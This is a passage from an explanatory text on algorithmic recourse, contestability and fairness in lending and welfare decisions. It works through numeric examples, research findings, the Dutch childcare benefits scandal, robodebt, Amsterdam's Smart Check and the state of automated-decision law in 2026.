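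*Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) made an early proposal to train models so that refused people in each group are, on average, equally far from approval. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) objects that this ignores how many people in each group are refused. The lender in the earlier example refuses 36% of group B and 18% of group A. If refused applicants in both groups need to repay 5,750 on average, recourse looks equal. But averaged over all applicants in each group, the cost is 2,070 per person for group B and 1,035 for group A. The second comparison is useful for assessing the overall pattern of lending, but of little use to refused applicants in group A, who have to repay the same average amount as those in group B.

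### When the model or the cutoff moves first

If the woman needs two years to save the money, the lender may have replaced its model by the time she returns. Barocas and colleagues report Wachter's proposal that the law should treat the lender's advice as a promise, so that she gets the loan if she follows it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on criminal law to reach a similar view. American law forbids punishing people under rules made after the act, and European law applies the milder of the old and new rules. A lender could likewise honour its old advice until a stated expiry date, or let her use whichever rule is easier to meet. A new applicant refused on the same facts might complain, but the lender can point to its promise as a good reason for treating them differently.

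Most researchers have instead tried to make the advice *robust*, so that it still works under most models the lender might adopt next. That usually means asking people to do more. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested three such methods on 39 datasets, in 7,020 runs. More robust advice generally pushed people towards the parts of the data where favourable outcomes were most common, which mostly reflect how the majority lives. It also tended to widen the gaps between groups in the cost of recourse, and some methods kept widening them even after the advice could become no more reliable.

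They argue that the lender should share the work by choosing, among equally accurate new models, one that honours the advice it has already given. If each model has a probability *p* of approving the woman once she has done her part, the chance that at least one of *k* independently drawn models does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 60%, three models raise her chance to about 94% without her having to repay any more. But the formula covers one applicant, and the lender has to use the same model for everybody. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 or 100 models for the whole population still helped, mostly where the advice was already moderately reliable. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no model consistent with all the old advice, and that the choice doesn't help her at other lenders. Because the lender can use only one model, this choice might also conflict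 with choosing the one that refuses the fewest good payers in group B.

Even if the model stays the same, advice can fail because too many people follow it. Suppose a university has 100 places and the successful applicants all scored above 80. It tells 150 rejected applicants to reach 80, and the next year they all do, in a field that is otherwise unchanged. The 100 places go to the people above 80, and all 150 are rejected again despite their effort. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026), the institution anticipates this when it decides whom to advise and how high each person should aim. On four real and two synthetic datasets, this made the advice much more reliable than quoting the old cutoff. Individual targets achieved the highest success rates but required more effort from those who followed them. A single target for everyone was often the better trade-off when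 a low or medium success rate was enough.

There are still only 100 places, though. If 40 rejected applicants get in by aiming for 90, 40 others lose their places. Jabbari's measure of success misses this loss because it counts only people who were initially rejected. The problem is worst for jobs and university places, and milder for loans if the lender can raise more money.

### What recourse means for each group

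A refused applicant needs to know how much to change, what to leave alone and how long the organisation will honour its advice. She also needs the truth when it is discouraging. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a would-be pilot who can qualify only by having risky eye surgery. Presenting the surgery as ordinary advice implies that anyone who declines it is solely to blame for not qualifying. They would therefore limit the burden that advice can place on an applicant, and have the organisation say plainly when even the least burdensome route exceeds that limit.

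Offering recourse commits the organisation to a promise that can cost it money. If the lender finds an investment that earns 2, its threshold rises to 84%, and keeping its promise to the woman at 80% costs it 2. It seems fair for the lender to bear this cost, since she spent 5,750 following its advice and it could have put an expiry date on the offer.

Society has an interest in whether this effort achieves anything. Paying off debt can make a household safer whatever the lender decides, but opening dummy accounts helps nobody once everyone does it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also suggest counting how often the cheapest route exceeds the limit on cost. If it does for half the people a lender refuses, better advice won't help them much, and the remedy probably has to come from wages, housing or the lending rules.

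Some people have no recourse, such as a borrower who has defaulted on a loan and whose lender's model counts any past default. Ustun and colleagues argue that a defendant who is predicted to reoffend should be able to change the prediction, for instance by clearing their criminal record, because otherwise some defendants may be condemned for their age alone. But clearing a record takes time, so it doesn't help a defendant whose bail hearing is the next day.

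In other cases recourse is possible but is the wrong remedy. Suppose a benefits agency's model flags an honest claimant for fraud because she has moved three times and has two bank accounts. The easiest way to lower her score might be to close one of the accounts. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano separate recourse from *appeal*, which is for decisions based on faulty data, and want every notice to offer both. But her file may be accurate, in which case she has no grounds for this kind of appeal. Closing the account might get her payments restarted, but no change she makes would withdraw the agency's false accusation.

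## Contestability and who can challenge what

*Contestability* means that people can challenge a decision or a system and have it corrected. The honest claimant whom the benefits agency flagged for fraud needs it because recourse can't clear her.

### Four things to challenge

Suppose the agency stopped her payments after its model flagged her for having two bank accounts and three recent addresses. She could object to any of four things.

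- *The facts*: she has moved only twice, and the third address belongs to someone with the same name.
- *The inference*: the facts are right, but she moved because her landlord sold the building, which has nothing to do with fraud.
- *The rule*: the agency shouldn't stop anyone's payments because of a 36% chance of fraud.
- *The use of the system*: the agency shouldn't score claimants for fraud at all, or not with this model.

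People want to challenge more than the facts. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten named the use of AI.

| Challenge to | Claimant | Agency | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Usually knows them best | Can check its records | Rarely knows them |
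| The inference | Can add what the model didn't know | Can compare scores with past investigations and question the vendor | Can look for patterns if it gets the data |
| The rule | Can show what it did to her | Can change it within the law | Can challenge it in court or parliament |
| The use of the system | Can object but seldom has the evidence | Can stop using it | Can debate it and forbid it |

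Inferences about the past are easier to contest than predictions. Bank statements might prove that the claimant committed no fraud, but nothing can prove that the woman with the 75% score will repay a loan. She can only tell the lender something it didn't know, such as that she has a new permanent contract, and ask for another estimate.

Even if the claimant proves her innocence, she hasn't shown that the model was wrong. Among people to whom a calibrated model gives a 40% chance of fraud, 60% are innocent, so the agency could lose most of their appeals without finding any fault in its scores. Together, those appeals would be evidence against the rule that stopped the payments, because so many of the people it affects are innocent, but no single claimant can see that from her own case.

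### What Australians asked for

In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on a voluntary ethics framework for AI. One of its eight principles was that anyone affected by an algorithm should have an efficient way to challenge its "use or output". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed this idea or related ones such as redress. Some submitters saw contestability as a democratic right, and others saw it as a means to fairness or accountability. Submitters broadly agreed that it should protect individuals from organisations that know much more than they do.

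Many wanted the principle to go further and include ways to challenge a system's training data, its decision rules, the part that people played in the decision and the effects on whole groups. Some wanted class actions. The information commissioner for the state of Victoria suggested extending the right to people whom an algorithm might affect in future, which would let the public challenge a system before it harmed anyone.

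On procedure, though, most submissions proposed the appeals already used for human decisions, such as an internal complaint followed by an ombudsman or a court. Many also insisted on a human reviewer. Lyons and colleagues wonder whether people simply preferred what they knew. A reviewer can check an address, but it is less clear what she should do about a model's inference. She might inspect the model, or she might ignore it and decide afresh, in which case somebody has to tell her which rules to follow. The submissions came mostly from universities and companies, so they are limited evidence of what benefit claimants would want.

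### Building contestability into a system

An appeal comes after the decision, when the claimant may already have missed a rent payment. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) reviewed research from 2016 to 2021 and identified five features that can make a system open to challenge throughout its life.

- *Built-in safeguards* limit what the system can do alone. For example, a second model run by another organisation could check each decision, and a person could examine the cases where the two models disagree.
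- *Interactive control* lets caseworkers, and sometimes decision subjects, correct an output or add information that the model lacked.
- *Explanations* give people enough to argue with, including why the organisation thinks the decision is a good one. The organisation has to log the data, the version of the model and the rules it used, or nobody can later reconstruct what happened.
- *Human review on request* lets a decision subject, or someone acting for her, exchange arguments with a person who can change the decision.
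- *Tools for scrutiny* are documents and performance figures that outsiders can use to challenge the system as a whole.

Interactive control and human review mostly help with disputes about facts and inferences. Challenging the rule or the use of the system requires evidence about many people, so it depends more on the tools for scrutiny.

Alfrink and colleagues also list six practices for organisations. These include assessing likely harms before building anything, involving affected people in the design, monitoring results after launch and giving outside bodies a supervising role.

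The framework collects other researchers' proposals without testing them, and some of its features could make decisions less fair. For example, the branch manager who waived the lender's threshold for his golf partner was using interactive control. Alfrink and colleagues recognise that human intervention can introduce bias, and recommend measuring whether decisions are better with or without it.

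### A working appeal

The claimant's appeal would need five things.

1. *Notice.* The agency tells her that it intends to stop her payments, that a model flagged her and how she can object. If it tells her only afterwards, she may learn of the problem when her rent payment bounces.
2. *Access to reasons.* She needs an allegation she can answer, such as "you didn't declare the account ending in 482", and the evidence for it. The weights in the model are much less useful to her.
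3. *A reviewer with power to overturn the decision.* The reviewer took no part in the original decision, can look beyond the score, listens to her and can restore her payments. An employee who sees only the model's output, or who can only pass on a recommendation, can't do this.
4. *A deadline.* She needs enough time to collect evidence, and the agency needs a date by which it must answer. If it misses the date, her payments should resume until it decides.
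5. *Correction of similar cases.* If the agency finds that it confused her with someone of the same name, it looks for other claimants with the same problem, pays them what it owes and fixes the way it matches records.

The fourth step has to work differently for a lender, which can't reasonably pay out a loan while it reconsiders the application. It could instead keep its offered interest rate open, so that a slow review doesn't make the loan more expensive.

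Correcting similar cases is probably the easiest step to leave out, because nobody is still complaining once the claimant has her money back. It is also the most important step with an automated system, which repeats its mistakes.

### Whether appeals make decisions seem fairer

In their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people recruited online a short story about Kim, whose bank has refused a loan. The researchers randomly varied four things: whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm was unsure, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. In one kind of appeal, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would reconsider. In the other, a new human reviewer would decide afresh using the original information.

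Explanations made participants rate the information Kim received as much fairer, accounting for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Appeals made the procedure seem fairer, and the corresponding figure was 14%. The two kinds of appeal did about equally well. Having an employee check uncertain cases made no detectable difference. Participants' ratings of the procedure predicted how fair they found the decision overall better than their ratings of the information did.

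The results look less encouraging when broken down. Participants rated, on a scale from −3 to 3, whether Kim had a voice in the process and any influence over the result.

| Appeal available | Kim had a voice | Kim had influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by a human reviewer | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Every average is below zero, so even with an appeal, participants tended to think that Kim had little say. They were judging a refusal that affected a stranger, in a study that typically took under eight minutes, and nobody in the story appealed. The experiment therefore measures how people judge the offer of an appeal, and a bank that offered appeals but rejected every one might have scored just as well.

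The finding about human oversight may not apply to other arrangements. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports later research in which human intervention did make decisions seem fairer. People's views depended on the decision-maker, the type of model and the source of the data. An employee who looks only at the algorithm's doubtful cases may be too remote from the decision to reassure anyone.

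Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked what people would need to contest a decision. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each read a fictional letter in which their own city said that it had found their home to be an illegal holiday let, that it used AI to detect such cases and that further action could bring a large fine. In the Amsterdam example, the penalty was up to €21,750 and the owner had six weeks to object by phone. The researchers based the case on a system that Amsterdam had designed but had not deployed as of January 2024.

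All the participants wanted to know why the city had flagged them, but they couldn't learn this from a list of weights. The sample explanation attributed 3.87 points of risk to the property's street code, which an owner can't rebut, and 2.5 to whether the report was anonymous. One participant asked for "the things I have actually missed" instead of numbers. People who imagined they had a licence expected to clear things up by showing it. They were more inclined to question the system itself when they imagined they had never rented out the home, because it is hard to prove that something didn't happen.

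Participants also wanted a reviewer who would listen and who understood AI, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes, and a few asked for compensation for their time. One suggested that the city talk to the owner before sending a warning, and stop the system from flagging that owner again if it had been wrong. The participants were property owners, and many were engineers, computer scientists or lawyers. If they felt they would need help, a benefits claimant with less money and education would probably need more.

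### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. For more than a decade, its tax authority treated many parents as fraudsters over minor errors and demanded everything back. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove that she had paid €500 of her own share could owe the full €10,000.

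From 2013 a self-learning model helped choose which applications officials would check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether applicants were Dutch nationals as an indicator of risk, and called this discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held dual-nationality records on 1.4 million people that it did not need. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

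Parents could object and go to court, but challenges failed at every level. Disputes about facts failed because parents often couldn't find out what they had done wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the tax authority had stopped the benefits of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency before establishing that they weren't entitled to them, and had then left the families waiting for answers. The model's inferences were also hard to contest, because the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications had no information about why the model had picked them, as Amnesty International reported in 2021. Parents who challenged the rule requiring full repayment lost because the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Hardly any parents could have challenged the use of the model, because they didn't know it existed.

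The parliamentary inquiry's report of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the recovery programme has since recognised more than 40,000.

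The model was only partly to blame. The repayment rule caused much of the harm, and officials started many of the investigations themselves. Even a perfect explanation of the risk score would not have helped a parent whose debt came from that rule, because the courts kept upholding it. But the model's secrecy removed one way of discovering that the tax authority was singling out people without Dutch nationality.

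### What appeals cost and what they find

Human review takes staff and time. In the Australian consultation, Adobe warned that internal reviews could burden small businesses, and National Australia Bank said that a human who remade a decision could introduce bias and inconsistency. The same objections are now arising in Colorado, where a law taking effect in January 2027 will require human review of some automated decisions. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, says the state hasn't estimated what its draft rules will cost. It asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the duty to comply, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. A group of consumer organisations, including the privacy group EPIC, has asked for stronger rules.

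The Chamber has an obvious interest in the answer, but businesses do need time to train reviewers, and a rushed review could become a formality. The cost of appeals also has to be weighed against what they achieve. Suppose the benefits agency stops payments to 10,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. Half of those 2,000 appeal, as do 1,000 of the people whose payments were rightly stopped, and each review costs 150. If the reviewers always get it right, the agency spends 300,000 to correct 1,000 wrongful decisions, or 300 each. That is a small expense if each wrongful decision would have cost the claimant 3,000.

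Appeals are more useful when the agency also uses them to find wrongly treated claimants who didn't appeal. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 successful appeals trace back to one payroll file that counted people's wages twice. Since only half of the wrongly treated claimants appealed, probably about 400 others have the same problem. The agency can find them by searching the file, without holding another hearing.

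An agency that considers only its own budget has little reason to do this, because every successful appeal costs it both the review and the benefit it must then pay. A lender has more to gain, since each good payer it finds among the people it refused is worth 10 to it. Lenders may therefore offer some borrowers a decent appeals process out of self-interest, but public agencies will usually need a legal duty and someone to enforce it.

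### People who never appeal

The search would not help the other 600 or so wrongly treated claimants in the example, whose cases have various causes. They may not know they can appeal, or may be too ill or frightened to try. If such obstacles are more common in one group, appeals also give a misleading picture of how the system treats each group. Suppose the 2,000 wrongful decisions fall equally on groups A and B, but 700 people in group A appeal and only 300 in group B. Anyone counting successful appeals would conclude that the model made more than twice as many wrongful decisions about group A.

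An audit can correct this. If reviewers recheck a random 500 of the 10,000 stopped claims, they should find about 100 wrongful decisions, with roughly 50 in each group. They would also need to check some claims the model didn't flag, because appeals reveal only the mistakes that hurt the decision subject. Nobody appeals against a payment they weren't entitled to, or a loan they won't be able to repay.

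Individual appeals can even help a bad system survive. Lyons and colleagues describe Australia's robodebt programme, which for four years compared welfare records with tax returns and automatically demanded repayments. It spread people's yearly income evenly across the year, so someone who earned 26,000 in six months and claimed benefits during the other six appeared to have earned 1,000 every fortnight while unemployed. Its letters pressed people to prove that they owed nothing. A tribunal overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using the system. The government conceded that the programme was unlawful and agreed to refund people only after a class action.

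Lyons and colleagues also cite the AI Now Institute, a research group, which found that governments had pointed to their appeals processes as a reason to resist reform. The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted to settle their own cases first, but they saw the value of acting together and thought a challenge to the system would be more realistic if several people had received the same letter. A group could compare cases, find a pattern and pay for an expert. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing individual appeals so that people can find others in the same position.

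Collective challenges can also include people who have not received an adverse decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* reports that the French family benefits agency scores 13 million households for the risk of fraud or overpayment, and that the system flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. More than 99% of the households have no investigation to contest in a given year, but they still have a stake in whether the state should score them. Civil society groups challenged the system in October 2024, alleging that it discriminated against marginalised people. The experts interviewed for the study warned that neither explanations nor appeals work well if the policy behind a system is flawed, as the Dutch repayment rule was.

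### Legal rights in late 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR allows an organisation to make a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

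The EU Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores extends these rights. If a credit agency had calculated the woman's 75% and the lender relied on it heavily, she could contest the score with the agency. Without the ruling, the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say a person had made the final decision. Even then, the agency can correct her file or revise its estimate, but only the lender can change the 80% threshold.

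In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. An organisation would be able to rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, though people would keep the right to contest it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed their position on the package. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations on the final text were still to come. The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

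Other parts of the package could also affect people's ability to contest decisions. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap. It relies mainly on companies, standards bodies and regulators to protect people, whereas the GDPR gives individuals rights of their own, as *Individual safeguards in the era of AI* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2025) explains.

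The UK relaxed its rules on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, though stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. These safeguards apply whenever no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if an employee approved the output without thinking.

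New rights in California and Colorado take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). California's rules let people opt out of automated technology in significant decisions, including those about jobs and loans. A business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The rules apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, and only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

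Colorado's law reaches further because it also covers technology that materially influences a decision made by a person. According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a news report from Taiwan (葉, 2026), an organisation will have to give notice before using such technology in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or public benefits. If the result is unfavourable, the organisation will have 30 days to explain in plain language what was decided, what role the technology played and how to request meaningful human review. The person can also have incorrect personal data corrected. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 an organisation will have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. If a Colorado lender ignored a refused applicant's request for review, the applicant could report it but couldn't sue under the act.

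## Choosing a policy when the three standards conflict

An employee who reviews a refused loan application needs a rule, and the applicant, the lender and the public may each want a different one. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 60 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 40 have a 75% chance. In group B, 30 have a 90% chance and 70 have a 75% chance. As before, the lender gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 40 on a default.

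Choosing a policy also requires putting numbers on the applicants' interests. In tests on German lending records, Gupta and colleagues assumed that a loan is worth 10 to an applicant who repays it and −5 to one who defaults. A refusal is worth −1 to an applicant who would have repaid and 0 to one who wouldn't. If *p* is an applicant's chance of repaying, a loan is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to her on average, and a refusal is worth −*p*. She is better off with the loan whenever *p* is above 5/16, or about 31%, but this lender wants to lend only above 80%. If the lender lends to someone with a 75% chance of repaying, it loses 2.5 on average and the applicant is 7 better off than if she were refused.

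| Policy | Lender's profit | Average benefit, group A | Average benefit, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend only above 80% | 450 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Lend to everyone | 175 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Give everyone at 75% a one-in-two chance | 312.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Give only group B's applicants at 75% a 57% chance | 351 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Lend to nobody | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Under 0.1 |

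### Weights, guarantees, priorities and negotiation

One method is to weight each side's result and add them up. If a point of average benefit to group B counts for as much as 50 of profit, lending only above 80% beats lending to everyone by 30. If it counts for 60, lending to everyone wins by 19. The lender can't tell from its records which weight is right. This method also lets a large enough gain outweigh any wrong. Yet if the lender refused the woman because of somebody else's credit file, the savings from not checking files wouldn't excuse the refusal.

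A minimum guarantee sets a level below which no group may fall, however much other groups would gain. A regulator might require an average benefit of at least 4 in each group, while the lender needs a profit of at least 300 to stay in business. Both lotteries in the table meet these requirements. If the regulator required 5 instead, no rule that treats equal scores equally could meet both. To reach 5, the lender would have to approve about 61% of the applicants at 75%, and its profit would fall to 283. Whoever sets the guarantees therefore needs to know which ones can be met together.

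An order of priority satisfies one standard completely before considering the next. Putting applicants' interests first would ruin the lender. A loan benefits anyone with more than a 31% chance of repaying, so the lender would have to approve people with a 35% chance and lose an average of 22.5 on each. Priority works much better for claims than for interests, because an organisation can finish satisfying a claim. Once the lender has made sure that the file belongs to the applicant and that the facts in it bear on repayment, it has given her sound grounds and can turn to its profit. Guarantees and priorities therefore suit what each group is owed, and weights are better for the interests that remain. What the lender is owed includes protection against punishment under rules that didn't exist when it made its loans.

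Negotiation leaves the choice to the parties, and the result depends heavily on what happens if they fail to agree. If the lender keeps its 80% threshold when talks break down, it has no reason to let its profit fall from 450 to 351. It has a strong reason to do so if a regulator would otherwise make it lend to everyone. Refused applicants can rarely threaten the lender with anything comparable.

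All four methods require somebody to say how much one value matters compared with another. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that people can't do this in the abstract, and Narayanan thinks designers of algorithms have overlooked the point. An official who prefers safety to freedom in one decision may prefer freedom in another, where safety would mean giving up much more freedom. She finds out how she weighs them by comparing actual policies. Narayanan illustrates the problem with organ allocation, where he says the move to algorithms gave utilitarian aims, such as saving the most years of life, priority over other values without much public debate.

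### Seeing the options before choosing

Gupta and colleagues propose first working out what each policy would do for the decision-maker and the subjects, and then letting the stakeholders choose, which is the order Lindblom would have wanted.

The analyst estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and assigns each combination of decision and outcome a value for the lender and a value for the applicant. She then calculates the lender's average result and each group's average benefit, *U*₁ and *U*₂, under each candidate policy. The social planner judges fairness by those two group averages. An *egalitarian* planner wants to minimize the gap |*U*₁ − *U*₂|. A *Rawlsian* planner wants to maximize the smaller of *U*₁ and *U*₂, even if the other group gains more.

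The analyst discards a policy if another is better for either the lender or the planner and no worse for the other party. The remaining policies are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative improves the result for one party without making it worse for the other. In the table above, the one-in-two lottery drops out under either planner because the lottery for group B alone earns the lender more, has a smaller gap and leaves the worse-off group with more. Lending to everyone also drops out for the egalitarian planner but stays in for the Rawlsian one, because it gives the worse-off group 6.9.

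Gupta and colleagues applied this to German Credit, a widely used set of 1,000 loan applications, with men and women as the two groups. When each group could have its own rule, the lender kept about 98% of its maximum profit at the Rawlsian planner's end of the range, but less than 75% when it eliminated the egalitarian gap. If men and women had to share one rule, the lender couldn't get close to a zero gap without a substantial loss. A regulator who decided in advance that fairness meant no gap would not have known how much more closing the gap cost than helping the worse-off group.

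They also tested rules that other researchers might have chosen, which best balance accuracy with equal treatment of good payers in the two groups. Many of these rules were poor choices when judged by what the lender and the applicants gained. Accuracy counts every mistake the same, while a default and a lost customer cost the lender different amounts.

### When a lottery helps

A lottery between policies can reduce a gap between groups that no threshold can reduce. Suppose one policy gives group A an average benefit of 6 and group B 2, and another gives group A 2 and group B 6. Each has a gap of 4. If the lender tosses a coin to choose between the policies, both groups can expect 4. The gap in expected benefit disappears, and the worse-off group's expected benefit doubles. The lender's expected profit is the average of its profits under the two policies.

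In practice, Gupta and colleagues randomise each decision instead of tossing one coin for everybody. An applicant with score *s* gets the loan with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*s* − γ)))

where γ is the score at which she has an even chance, and β controls how much luck matters. With γ at 80% and β at 10, the woman with the 75% score would have a 38% chance of the loan. With β at 30 her chance would be 18%, and with β at 100 it would be below 1%, which is nearly a firm threshold. At β = 10, though, the lender would also refuse 27% of the applicants who score 90%.

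Lotteries add nothing when thresholds already give the best mixtures. According to Gupta and colleagues, an egalitarian planner benefits from lotteries when the lender gains much more from a good loan than it loses on a bad one. For a Rawlsian planner to benefit, the lender's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group.

They compared the two kinds of rule on invented credit and hiring data, the German Credit dataset, 98,859 records from the company Home Credit, and records of 4,559 intensive-care patients with sepsis. For the patients, the decision was whether to put them on a ventilator. The scores below are for the egalitarian planner and measure how good a range of trade-offs each kind of rule offered on data held back for testing. A score of 1 would mean that the decision-maker and the planner could both have everything they wanted.

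| Dataset | One threshold for all | One lottery rule for all | A threshold for each group | A lottery rule for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented credit data | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Invented hiring data | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German Credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Lotteries often helped, but separate rules for each group helped far more, though such rules are also the most likely to break discrimination law. When everyone shared a rule, a lottery made little difference on German Credit and none on the sepsis data. For the Rawlsian planner, lotteries changed the score by at most 0.02 on each of the five datasets.

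### Assumed values and average applicants

Gupta and colleagues chose the values of good and bad outcomes themselves, with some borrowed from earlier work, and say they are only illustrative. Some are hard to believe. In the invented credit data, the lender gains about 28.5 from a good loan and loses 0.44 on a bad one, so it would profit from lending to anyone with more than a 1.5% chance of repaying. For German Credit, they set the loss on a default at 1% of the amount lent. A lender that loses so little wants to approve almost everyone, which is also what the applicants want. That may be why the lender could do nearly as well as possible for the worse-off group while keeping 98% of its profit.

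The case for lotteries depends on the same assumption. In the researchers' tests on invented credit data, lotteries helped only when the gain from a good loan was larger than the loss on a bad one. The lender in the running example gains 10 and loses 40, so it is far from meeting this condition. Lotteries help it in the first table only because so many applicants have the same score that no threshold can approve some of them and refuse the rest.

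Better estimates are possible for at least some of these values. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that respondents valued liberty so highly that no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough to detain. Other methods might produce different values, but a court that used none of them would still be setting a value on liberty through its threshold for detention.

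The lottery for group B brings both groups' averages to 4.8, but about 30 of the 70 people in it still get nothing. The groups can also be close together without anyone doing well. If the lender had to use thresholds, lending to nobody would leave the smallest gap between them, so it would be Pareto-optimal for an egalitarian planner. Gupta and colleagues call every Pareto-optimal policy a legitimate choice, which can't be right if one of those policies is to lend to nobody.

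A lottery would also be hard to justify to the people who lose it. The lender could honestly tell the woman with the 75% score that she had an 18% chance and was unlucky. She might accept that for a scarce kidney, where Vredenburgh's argument for weighted lotteries is strongest. For a loan, she could ask why the lender didn't make more of them, or apply again every week until she won. The lottery for group B is even harder to justify, because a man in group A with the same score has no chance. In one of the researchers' own examples, on German Credit, the policy applied an almost firm threshold to one sex and a much softer one to the other. The researchers recommend confining randomness to uncertain cases, explaining it clearly and keeping it open to audit. That would make a lottery easier to defend, though not to someone who had worse odds than an applicant of the other sex with the same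 score.

### Who speaks for each group

A negotiation needs someone to represent each party. The lender has managers, who can at least be held to what they agree. Applicants have no obvious representative, because approved and refused applicants want different things, and next year's applicants don't yet know they will apply. Society has regulators and elected politicians, but a family that loses its breadwinner to a wrongful detention may not feel that either represents them.

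Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to decide how to assess the fairness of a credit model, a job that experts normally do. Experts often check one or two legally protected characteristics, apply the same fairness measure to each and accept a conventional limit, such as a difference of up to 10% between groups. The participants, who stood in for potential borrowers, each worked through the German Credit data with a researcher, thinking aloud. They chose which characteristics to compare people on, ranked those characteristics, matched each one to a measure and decided how much unfairness they would tolerate.

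Participants looked far beyond age and gender, the only protected characteristics among the 20 in the dataset. They picked different measures for different contexts, and some wanted to design their own. The limits they set varied from person to person but were stricter than usual practice. So people without training can do more than name a favourite definition of fairness, which is all that many earlier studies asked of them.

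The study is less helpful on how to combine the participants' answers, because they worked separately and didn't have to settle their disagreements. Stricter limits on more characteristics are also harder to satisfy together, because narrowing a gap between men and women can widen one between young and old. A lender that applied all 26 sets of limits might find that no model met them.

Some people don't want to choose a measure at all. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions. A right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of AI in these decisions. The study calls for involving vulnerable groups in the design of such systems. But this only makes sense if there will be a system, and the main dispute in Amsterdam was whether to have one.

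### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed most of the available advice on building a fair model. The project is well documented because the city gave its code to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, and ran tests for them on data it couldn't legally share. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

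When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it investigated and save €2.4 million a year.

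The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it if necessary and a third would make the decision.

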